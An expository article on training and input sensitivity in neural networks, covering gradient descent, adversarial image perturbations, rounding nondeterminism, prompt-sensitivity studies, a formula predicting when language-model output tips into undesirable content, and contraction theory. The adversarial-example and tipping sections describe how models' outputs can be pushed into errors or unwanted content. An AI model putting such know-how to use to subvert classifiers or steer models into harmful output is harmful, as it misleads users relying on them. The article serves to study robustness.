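# Contractive learning and input sensitivity in neural networks

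## Sensitivity in training and sensitivity in the trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure finds those numbers by making repeated small corrections until the function does well on a collection of examples. Sensitivity can refer to how much the network would change if training had gone slightly differently, or to how much the finished network's answer would change if its input were slightly different.

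Training sensitivity is how much the trained network changes when its training data, starting weights or arithmetic change slightly. Input sensitivity is how much a trained network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Contractive learning, in which slightly different training runs become more alike as training proceeds, directly concerns training sensitivity. A three-step argument links contractive learning to input sensitivity, and then to failures in unusual cases.

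### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Large language models have billions of them, though a toy network may have only four. Most parameters are weights, which multiply values passing from one part of the network to the next, and people often use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. Here, θ denotes the full list of parameters, and f_θ(x) denotes the network's output for an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph.

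Training needs examples with known answers and a measure of error. For each training example (x_i, y_i), where y_i is the correct answer, a loss function puts a number on the discrepancy between f_θ(x_i) and y_i. The overall loss is the average over all N examples, which Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, write in the standard way:

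L(θ) = (1/N) Σ l(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The procedure moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a number, usually small, that the engineer picks before training. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w computes f(x) = wx, and its one training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 2. With squared error, the loss is (w − 2)² and its slope is 2(w − 2). If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the slope is −4 and the first step moves w to 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4. The slope there is −3.2, so the second step moves w to 0.72. Further steps bring w closer to 2, where the loss is zero.

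Real training differs from this mostly in its size and its randomness. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step would be slow, so engineers usually estimate it from a small random batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

A network could in principle achieve a low loss on the training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold back some similar examples, the test data, and check the network on those. MIT Technology Review's *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (2020) describes the usual practice as considering the model finished once it passes that test.

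Many networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest score. If a network gives a photograph a score of 5.2 for "bus" and 5.1 for "lorry", it answers "bus", just as it would with scores of 9 and 1. The margin is the difference between the top two scores, which is 0.1 in the first case and 8 in the second. A language model similarly scores every possible next word fragment, but it often picks at random among the high-scoring ones instead of always taking the top one.

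### Two maps

Training is itself a function, or map. Into it go the training data, the starting weights (usually random) and the random choices made along the way, and out of it comes a finished list of parameters. The finished network is a second map, which takes an input to an output with the parameters fixed. Call the first map T, the data S, the starting weights θ₀ and the random choices r. The answer to a query x is then

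answer = f_θ(x), where θ = T(S, θ₀, r).

Training sensitivity concerns changes to S, θ₀, r or numerical rounding, while input sensitivity concerns changes to x with θ fixed.

The one-weight network shows that sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weight are separate quantities. If the weight changes by Δw and the input by Δx, the output wx changes by wΔx + xΔw + ΔwΔx. With w = 0.01 and x = 1000, the output is 10. Adding 1 to the input changes the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.01 to the weight doubles the output. If the two values are swapped, the sensitivities swap as well. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture discusses the same three effects in a layer of a real network, whose output can change because the input changed, because the weights changed, or because the two changes interact. Training sensitivity also depends on how far a small difference in the training run moves the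 final weights.

Training sensitivity could affect a bank that refits its loan model every month with the same settings and almost the same records. The April model might reject an applicant whom the March model would have accepted, even though her form is unchanged. MIT Technology Review reported a similar effect in work by a group of 40 Google researchers, led by Alex D'Amour, who used identical training processes to produce multiple models. All the models passed the ordinary test, but small differences between them, which depended on things such as the random starting values, could lead to large variation in performance in real use.

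The initial difference can be very small. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took otherwise identical training runs and disturbed one slightly. Even extremely small disturbances reliably made the runs diverge if they came early in training, but the effect faded rapidly as training went on. Ly and Gong used a one-bit change, the smallest that a computer can register in a starting weight. In their main example, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with half of the labels deliberately corrupted, and a one-bit change made training end in a different place in 47.7% of cases.

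That figure needs careful interpretation because it measures differences in parameters, and two networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the output. Ly and Gong therefore also measured churn, the share of individual cases on which two nearly identically trained networks disagree. Churn levelled off at about 2.9%, however close together the two runs started. This number is smaller than the parameter difference, but more relevant to anyone who uses a network. Ly and Gong report the same qualitative pattern in their other configurations, including ones without corrupted labels.

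Most people who have used a chatbot have seen input sensitivity. Rewording a question without changing its meaning may change the substance of the answer. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with such systems, lists prompt wording, the earlier conversation and the operator's hidden instructions among the things to which the output is sensitive. Image classifiers can be sensitive to their input too. The textbook chapter *Future of AI*, in *Deep Learning with Python*, describes adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered on purpose so that a network misclassifies them.

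*An AI Odyssey, Part 2* also reports that the same prompt can produce different answers even when random word selection is turned off. This variation is neither kind of sensitivity described above, because the parameters and the query stay the same. Anyone testing a chatbot for input sensitivity has to separate the effect of rewording from this variation, for instance by asking each version of the question several times.

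The word "input" is also ambiguous. To a learning theorist, the algorithm is the training procedure, its input is the training data, and its output is an entire network. To a user, the input is the query. Algorithmic stability concerns input in the theorist's sense. It is the property that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss on any case. The word "stable" is ambiguous too. *Analytic and Variational Stability of Deep Learning Systems* (2025) points out that statistical learning theory defines stability by the response to altered training data, while a separate literature studies it through Jacobians, the matrices of first derivatives that describe how a map stretches or shrinks small changes.

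The two kinds of sensitivity also share metaphors. The butterfly in Kwok and colleagues' title stands for a small disturbance to a training run. In an essay on language models, aphyr uses the same metaphor for finished models, whose answers change with the formatting of a prompt or the order of logically independent sentences. In Ly and Gong's work, a "basin of attraction" is a region of starting weights that all lead to the same training outcome, but the Italian newspaper Alto Adige describes these basins as sectors of data. Its readers could easily think that the study measured how networks respond to queries.

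### Two senses of "at the margins"

People who worry about networks failing "at the margins" may have either of two kinds of case in mind.

The first is a case close to a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two leading scores tie and the answer switches. Here a small change in either the input or the weights can flip the answer. Let the one-weight network output "yes" whenever wx is greater than 1. With w = 2 the boundary lies at x = 0.5, so an input of 0.49 gets a "no" and an input of 0.51 gets a "yes". If a slightly different training run had ended at w = 2.1, the boundary would lie at about x = 0.476, and the same input of 0.49 would get a "yes".

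The second kind is a case with few or no similar examples in the training data. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains that as the weights change, the boundary moves through the input space, but the number of training errors changes only when the boundary crosses a training example. Where examples are sparse, the boundary can move a long way without changing that number.

A case can be borderline without being rare. Untidy handwriting produces plenty of digits halfway between a 4 and a 9, and any large collection of handwriting will contain many of them. The reverse also occurs. Nautilus describes a network that correctly identifies a yellow school bus seen from the front on a country road, but labels the same bus a snowplough when it lies on its side across the road. Few training photographs show overturned buses. Yet the network's confidence in "snowplough" was high, so by its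 own scores this was no close call. (Confidence reflects the lead in score, which is not quite the same as distance from the boundary. How the two relate depends on how steeply the scores change with the input.)

The difference also affects what counts as a failure. Calling the bus a snowplough is a failure because nobody who saw it would make that mistake. Two careful people may disagree about the untidy digit, and perhaps the image doesn't contain enough information to settle it.

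### The argument in three steps

The argument connects training to these failures as follows.

1. Gradient descent on neural networks is not contractive: two slightly different training runs need not draw together.
2. Therefore trained networks are input-sensitive: they can give very different answers to nearly identical inputs.
3. Therefore they fail unpredictably at the margins, on borderline cases and on rare ones.

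This argument is a reconstruction from parts that appear separately in different authors' work. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine, 2022) proves that contractive training is algorithmically stable, which is a result about the first map. The move from step 2 to step 3 resembles aphyr's reasoning that people find it hard to predict what a language model will do because small changes to a prompt produce large changes in the answer.

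Other writers reach a similar conclusion more directly. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new cases. They conclude that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance of safety. D'Amour's group raised a related concern about models that pass the same test. Both arguments go directly from training to behaviour on unfamiliar cases, without requiring the trained network to be sensitive to small changes in its input. Step 2 is therefore the distinctive part of the three-step argument, and it is where the subject changes from the first map to the second.

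Step 3 also introduces a standard of correctness, since an output counts as a failure only if there is a right answer. A large response to a small change can be correct. For example, inserting "not" into a sentence should change the answer.

"Unpredictably" also has two senses. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic researchers who looked at whether a model answers the same problem consistently across many attempts, and who found that its failures were more scattered on harder tasks. By that measure, a network that calls the overturned bus a snowplough every time fails consistently. Its failure is still unpredictable to the people deploying it if they could not have foreseen that case from its test results. Step 3 requires this second sense.

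The best response to such failures depends on their cause. One option is to patch them individually. According to Deep Learning with Python, more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing language models' failures and supplying better answers, and even a patched prompt will fail again after a small rewording. A more general option is to scale up, with more parameters, more data, or more computation in training or in answering. If networks fail on overturned buses mainly because they have seen so few, more data is the obvious thing to try. But if the failures come from the way training responds to small differences, adding data to the same procedure might leave the cause in place. It would then be better to improve stability by changing the training, or the network itself, so that small differences stay small.

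## How a small input change becomes a large output change

A tiny change to a photograph can alter a trained network's answer because thousands of tiny effects add up, each layer can amplify the change it receives, and a classifier turns smoothly varying scores into a single choice. In language models, a small change can also grow because each word fragment the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

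### Many small changes add up

A computer stores a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels as 10,000 brightness values between 0 for black and 1 for white. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "bus" if the total is above zero. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, we can raise the total by brightening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. A viewer would hardly notice, because each change is only 1% of the range from black to white. But each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the total, so all 10,000 together add 10.

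The general rule appears in work by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. If no input may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in a linear score is n × ε × the average size of the weights, where n is the number of inputs. For a given average weight, a larger image therefore allows a larger change, even though no single pixel moves further. (Networks with more inputs often have smaller weights, which slows this growth. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the largest change still grows in proportion to √n.)

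Szegedy and colleagues brought adversarial examples in deep networks to wide attention in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the adding-up argument as an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The argument applies beyond linear classifiers because a smooth function responds almost linearly to a small enough change. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a convolutional network, a type long used for images. They computed invisible changes to a photograph of a peacock that made the network label it "scorpion", "Rottweiler" or "toaster", depending on the change. According to their survey, experiments suggest that every convolutional network has this weakness on almost any image.

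These changes work because all the pixels move in a coordinated way. If each pixel in the linear example moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions of +0.001 and −0.001 would mostly cancel. The typical total would be 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundred times smaller than the coordinated total. An engineer who tested the classifier by adding random noise to photographs would therefore find it very steady, even though a coordinated change of the same size per pixel would still shift the output greatly. Such a test measures average sensitivity, the response to a typical small change, but can miss worst-case sensitivity, the response to the most damaging one. Bastounis and colleagues report a theorem on linear and quadratic classifiers in which robustness to random changes exceeds robustness to worst-case changes by a factor proportional to √n. For a million-pixel image, that factor is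 on the order of a thousand.

Whether a change is small also depends on how one measures it. The usual measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 is a change of length 1 by this measure, and so is turning one pixel from black to white. The first change can move the score by 10, while the second moves it by 0.1.

### Layers multiply

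Each layer of a deep network works on the output of the one before. Suppose each layer enlarges a small difference by a factor of 1.2. After 50 layers, the difference has grown by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. With a factor of 0.8 per layer, the same difference would shrink to about one seventy-thousandth of its size. A modest change in the factor per layer therefore determines whether a deep network amplifies small differences or shrinks them.

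The input Jacobian describes this gain for very small changes. It is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. Multiplying the table by a small input change gives approximately the change in output. In the one-weight network f(x) = wx, the input Jacobian is w. For a larger network, the norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which it stretches a small input change in any direction.

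The input Jacobian usually differs from one input to another. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, so the Jacobian norm never exceeds it. If a network had a Jacobian norm of 1 around every photograph but 1,000 around some patterns of static, its Lipschitz constant would be at least 1,000. The linear bus classifier has the same Jacobian at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is the norm of that Jacobian, 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. This matches the earlier result that a change of length 1 moved the score by 10.

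Computing the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is hard, so people often work with an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies a simple curve, the activation function, to every number that results. The input Jacobian of the whole network is therefore a product:

J = D_L W_L × … × D_3 W_3 × D_2 W_2

Layer 1 is the input, and each D holds the slopes of the activation function in one layer. The norm of a product can't exceed the product of the norms, so if no activation slope exceeds K, the network's gain is at most K^(L−1) times the product of the weight matrices' norms, as Bastounis and colleagues show.

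This bound usually overstates the true gain because it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. For example, suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but every difference leaves the pair at its original size. For 25 such pairs, the bound is 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, while the true gain is still 1. Activation functions widen the gap further. The sigmoid, a common S-shaped function, has a slope of 1/4 at its steepest point and much less elsewhere, yet the bound uses 1/4 for every unit.

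A huge product of layer norms is therefore weak evidence that a network is sensitive. A small product does prove that the network is steady, so engineers can ensure steadiness by keeping each layer's norm small during training, though this somewhat reduces accuracy.

Measuring the Jacobian at particular inputs avoids the problem. Novak and colleagues did this for thousands of trained image classifiers in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Networks with smaller Jacobian norms at the test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that lowering the norm would improve a given network. Their norm also measures average sensitivity across all directions, so a network with a relatively small norm could still have one steep direction.

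### Choosing the top answer

A classifier's scores may vary smoothly with its input, but it answers with the highest-scoring class, so the answer changes abruptly when another class takes the lead. If "bus" scores only 0.1 higher than "lorry", a shift of just over 0.1 in lorry's favour changes the answer to "lorry". The user sees only the new answer, not the small change in scores that caused it.

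A change to the input is guaranteed not to flip the answer if it is shorter than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the lead. Suppose "bus" leads by 2 and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 10. A change of length d to the photograph can reduce the lead by at most 10 × d, so "bus" still wins if d is less than 0.2. The lead's constant can be larger than the constant of each score. If each of the two scores has a constant of 10, one may fall while the other rises, so the lead's constant could be as high as 20. The guarantee would then cover only changes shorter than 0.1.

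The guarantee doesn't imply that a change of length 0.2 will flip the answer. Bastounis and colleagues estimate the distance to the nearest flip by treating the network as linear near the photograph and dividing the margin by the local slope of the lead. If that slope is 1, the estimated distance is about 2, ten times the guaranteed distance. If it is 10, the two distances are equal. An answer with a large margin can therefore be easier to flip than one with a small margin, if its lead has a steeper slope.

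Having many input dimensions is one reason that points lie close to the decision boundary, whichever classifier is used. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with random points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the correct answer is "A" in the northern hemisphere and "B" in the southern. In three dimensions, many points lie far from the equator, but in 10,000 dimensions, their argument implies that at least 99% lie within 0.1 of the plane dividing the hemispheres. A small move from almost any point can therefore change the correct answer, and the same must be true of any accurate classifier's answer.

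If real images were like this, no training method could make an accurate classifier stable under small input changes. But real photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and the altered peacock still looks like a peacock to people, so its correct label hasn't changed. The sphere example shows that high dimension can be enough to cause sensitivity, but not how much of real classifiers' sensitivity it explains.

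### One changed token alters what follows

Each time a language model selects a token, or word fragment, it adds the token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text. If a slight disturbance changes which token the model selects, it computes the next scores from a different text. A difference of a thousandth in one score can therefore change a word, which can affect every later score.

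The disturbance can be as small as a rounding error. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives a sum that also rounds down to 1.

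A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the type of processor, the number of processors sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they handle together. This is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers even when random word selection is off. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying dependence on the batch as a primary cause of this variation in most language-model services. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people's requests arrived at the same time.

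Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 setups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The prompts and parameters stayed the same, and the models always chose the top-scoring token. On AIME'24, a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 9.15 percentage points across the setups with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

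The set has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points on the larger MATH500 set, but the questions did not cause the variation on either set.

On AIME'24, the two models that write out long reasoning before answering varied more than the two that don't, which had standard deviations of 1.71 and 1.92 points. One reason may be that longer answers give rounding more chances to change a token. If rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping any given token, an answer of 200 tokens would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one flip, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about a 63% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in the reasoning models often had nearly equal probabilities. At one point where two runs diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the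 second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Many such flips must be harmless, since two differently worded lines of reasoning can reach the same answer. Rounding effects show that a very small change can switch a model's answer when two tokens are almost tied, although rounding doesn't change the prompt.

### Rewording the prompt

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, so replacing a word with a synonym or adding a space makes the input jump. Two prompts that mean the same to a reader needn't be close together numerically. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a function of these numbers and approximates the change in output with a Taylor expansion, which multiplies the function's slopes by the jump and then adds corrections for larger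 jumps.

Early measurements suggested that the effect was very large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. One study found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that differed only in features such as separators, capital letters and spacing. In another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%. A third study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the prompts could change how the models ranked. The gaps in the first two studies are the widest among all the prompts that the researchers tried, so they describe something close to worst-case sensitivity.

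The marking method may also have inflated them. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 differently worded or formatted templates. They compared marking by automatic rules with marking by a second language model. The rules either looked for an answer in a fixed form or compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to the listed options. The second model read each answer and decided whether it matched the correct one.

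On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the automatic rules. The standard deviation was 28 points under these rules and 0.5 points under the second method. The second method also ranked the four open models more consistently across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity came from the marking. The two methods gave similar results on the MATH questions, for which the automatic rules could recognise equivalent formulas.

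The evidence is strong for average accuracy, but it doesn't extend to individual questions. Human annotators checked all 12 answers to each question in a sample of 50 from each set. Across the six sets, 27% of the sampled questions had both correct and incorrect answers, depending on the template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge shows how both results can hold at once. Its overall accuracy barely moved, yet 14% of the sampled questions went from right to wrong or back depending on the template. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, just as two training runs can reach the same test score while disagreeing on individual cases. A company choosing between models can take comfort from the stable average, but a person with one question to ask can't rely on it in the same way. (Two randomly chosen templates would disagree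 less often than 27% of the time, since that figure counts a question if any of the 12 differs.)

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and most were small. The figures show that prompt sensitivity can remain even when answers are graded carefully, but they are a poor guide to how large it is in the strongest models of late 2026.

### A formula for when the answers turn

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026), by the George Washington University physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, offers a formula for predicting some sudden changes in a language model's output, in which a model that has been producing acceptable sentences starts producing undesirable ones. They released a first version of the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

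The formula describes one attention head, a unit that mixes the vectors of earlier tokens and gives more weight to those that have a larger dot product with the current token's vector. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Let A be the vector for the prompt, B a vector for acceptable content and D a vector for undesirable content. After n acceptable outputs, the head mixes A with n copies of B. The next output is undesirable if this mixture has a larger dot product with D than with B.

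The prompt contributes A · (D − B) to the lead of D, and each acceptable output contributes B · (D − B). The prompt also carries a weight of exp(B · (A − B)) relative to one acceptable output. Setting the total to zero gives the tipping point:

n* = [A · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (A − B))

In this account, each output is fed back into the input, and the outputs switch from acceptable to undesirable when the total passes zero, where B and D are tied. If the prompt already favours D, the output is undesirable from the start. If the prompt favours B but each acceptable output shifts the total slightly towards D, the switch comes later. For example, suppose the weighted contribution of the prompt is −3.5 and each acceptable output adds 1. After three outputs the total is −0.5, so the fourth output is also acceptable. The total is then +0.5, so the fifth output is undesirable. If acceptable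 outputs shift the total towards B instead, the switch never happens.

The order of a conversation matters because everything said earlier enters the mixture. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a demonstration in which Johnson and Huo asked OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model, the same questions in different orders. Its answers were acceptable when a question about vaccines came first, but not when that question came last.

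A larger test used seven open models and three prompts on contentious subjects, making 21 cases. The researchers represented B and D by averaging the vectors of a few sample phrases, then predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 correct predictions out of 19, while Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 out of 21. A companion preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), gives both figures and explains that the smaller total leaves out two cases close to the boundary, one of which the formula predicted correctly. Two cases prove little, but small changes to the prompt matter most near the boundary, so the 18 out of 19 figure excludes the hardest cases.

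The success rate should also be compared with a naive baseline rather than a coin toss, because the cases don't divide evenly between "immediately" and "later". In the earlier six-model version of the test, a naive baseline was right in 13 of 18 cases. Guessing with that success rate would get 19 or more of 21 cases right about 4% of the time, compared with about once in 9,000 attempts for a coin toss. Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence, because the cases share three prompts and several closely related models. The test also scored only the category, so it doesn't show that the formula can predict how many acceptable sentences will come first.

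Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the approach was like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug. He said that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the tests used old and basic models. He also said the results didn't provide significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replied that the open models have the same basic design as the leading systems, and that some he tested were fairly large. In the 21-case test, only Pythia-12B had more than a billion parameters.

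In a later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head model and derive a version for many layers. In the companion preprint, they also put their example vectors through a complete transformer layer, the building block of these models, with ten heads and random weights. The change came after an average of 5.1 steps over 50 trials, compared with 4 for the single head. This suggests that the other components don't necessarily remove the effect, though random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones.

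They also tracked the lead of D over B through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. On contested prompts it grew to between 327 and 405 times its early size, compared with 25 times for a question about the capital of France. The lead is a different quantity from the small differences that successive layers multiply, though its growth looks similar. It is a dot product of two vectors that both change from layer to layer, so if each grew twentyfold, the lead could grow 400-fold. A test of input sensitivity would also need to track the difference between two similar prompts, and this measurement tracks only one prompt at a time.

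Huo and Johnson argue that such failures are foreseeable engineering risks. If they are right, a network that is highly sensitive near a tie could still give warning that a tie was close. However, someone would first have to choose sample phrases for the acceptable and undesirable answers, so the warning would cover only the kinds of failure that people have already thought of. Nautilus adds that the formula works less well when several answers compete, or when the meaning depends on a negative, as in "the Earth is not flat".

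## What it means for learning to be contractive

The three-step argument starts from the claim that gradient descent on neural networks is not contractive. Testing this claim requires an exact definition of "contractive", which builds on the simpler idea of a contraction mapping.

A contraction mapping is a rule that moves points so that the distance between any two of them shrinks by at least a fixed factor. "Halve the number and add 1" is an example. Repeating this rule takes 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and takes 10 to 6, 4 and 3. The gap between the two sequences falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and both approach 2, which is called a fixed point because the rule leaves it unchanged. A contraction mapping can't have two fixed points, because the distance between them would never shrink.

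*Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) traces contraction theory to Stefan Banach's work of 1922. Banach's theorem guarantees that repeatedly applying a contraction mapping leads to the same fixed point from every starting point, and that the distance to that point shrinks exponentially.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent also repeats a rule: it replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(θ) is the gradient. Suppose two runs have parameters that differ by a small amount δ. Their gradients then differ by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. After one step, the difference between the runs is

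new δ ≈ (I − ηH)δ

Here I is the identity matrix, and I − ηH is the Jacobian of the gradient step. In a direction where the loss has curvature h (an eigenvalue of the Hessian), the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The one-weight network with loss (w − 2)² has a curvature of 2, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.8. The weight's distance from the minimum at w = 2 therefore fell from 2 to 1.6 and then to 1.28.

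With more than one parameter, the curvature usually depends on the direction. The loss ½θ₁² + 5θ₂² has a curvature of 1 in its shallow direction and 10 in its steep one. A learning rate of 0.1 gives factors of 0.9 and 0, so a difference in the steep direction vanishes in one step, while a difference in the shallow direction shrinks by a tenth per step. A learning rate of 0.25 gives factors of 0.75 and −1.5. In the steep direction, the two runs now swap sides at every step because the factor is negative, and the gap between them grows by half each time. After ten steps, it is about 58 times its original size.

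The table shows the possibilities for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature h | Factor 1 − 0.1h | Effect of one step on a small difference |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.5 | grows |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | shrinks |
| 15 | −0.5 | shrinks and changes sign |
| 20 | −1 | keeps its size and changes sign |
| 25 | −1.5 | grows and changes sign |

Two runs therefore draw together in every direction only if all the curvatures lie strictly between 0 and 2/η. Negative curvature pushes the runs apart, a flat direction leaves their initial gap unchanged, and too large a learning rate makes them overshoot. The upper limit applies to the largest curvature, called the sharpness, which researchers can measure in real networks.

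Random batches complicate the comparison because each batch has its own loss and so its own map. Kozachkov and colleagues therefore compare two runs that receive the same batches in the same order. They call training contractive in expectation if the average distance between the runs shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. If the runs received different batches, the randomness could keep them apart even on a bowl-shaped loss.

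### The continuous-time definition

Theorists often replace the separate steps with a smooth path called gradient flow, along which the parameters move with velocity −∇L(θ). This removes the learning rate, and with it the possibility of overshooting. Davydov and Bullo state that, for a broad class of systems, the smooth flow is contractive exactly when some sufficiently small step size makes the step-by-step version contractive.

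The standard definition comes from Lohmiller and Slotine (1998), in *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems*. It applies to any smooth system in which the velocity of a point x is f(x, t), where t is time. The system is contractive if there are a metric M and a rate λ > 0 such that, everywhere and at all times,

dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2λM

- J is the Jacobian of f, which describes how the velocity changes from one point to a neighbouring one. For gradient flow, J = −H.
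- Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.
- M is a symmetric matrix that defines length. It gives a small difference δ the squared length δᵀMδ, which must be positive unless δ is zero. M may vary with position and time.
- dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along the path of a run.
- λ is the contraction rate.

The sign ≤ means that δᵀ(left side)δ is no larger than δᵀ(right side)δ for every δ. The number on the left is the rate of change of the squared length of δ, so the squared length shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.5, for example, at most 37% of a gap remains after two units of time. The same bound holds for runs that are far apart if we measure the distance between them along the shortest path according to M.

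In the simplest case, M is the identity matrix and length has its ordinary meaning. For gradient flow, the condition then reduces to H ≥ λI, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least λ in every direction at every point. Such a loss is called strongly convex with parameter λ. Davydov and Bullo point out that gradient flow contracts at rate λ in ordinary distance if and only if the loss has this property.

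The definition requires only that some suitable metric exists, and this need not be ordinary distance. If ordinary distance were the only choice, the fact that neural networks rarely have convex losses would almost settle the first step of the argument.

### How a change of metric can help

Wensing and Slotine (2020), in *Beyond convexity*, give an example of a non-convex loss on which gradient flow is nevertheless contractive:

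L(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂²

The minimum is at (0, 0). At (2, 2), the curvature across the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ is −6, so two runs that start just on either side of that line initially separate. Solving the equations for a very small gap shows that it grows by 25% by the time the runs reach (1, 1), then shrinks to zero as they approach the minimum. Wensing and Slotine supply a metric in which the gap shrinks the whole way, at a rate of at least 2. In their metric, the same difference across the diagonal is about 2.2 times as long at (2, 2) as at the minimum. This factor falls quickly enough as the runs move inwards to more than offset the temporary growth in ordinary distance.

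A better-known example is the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisation methods:

L(x₁, x₂) = 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)²

The Rosenbrock function has its minimum at (1, 1), in a long curved valley. It is not convex, since its curvature along the x₁ direction is −398 at (0, 1). But the new coordinates z₁ = 10(x₁² − x₂) and z₂ = x₁ − 1 turn it into z₁² + z₂², which has a curvature of 2 in every direction at every point. Gradient flow in the new coordinates therefore contracts at rate 2.

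In the original coordinates, that path is natural gradient flow, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M. Wensing and Slotine show that natural gradient flow on the Rosenbrock function contracts at rate 2 in the corresponding metric. Their calculation doesn't establish that plain gradient flow contracts in this metric, because it takes a different route down the valley.

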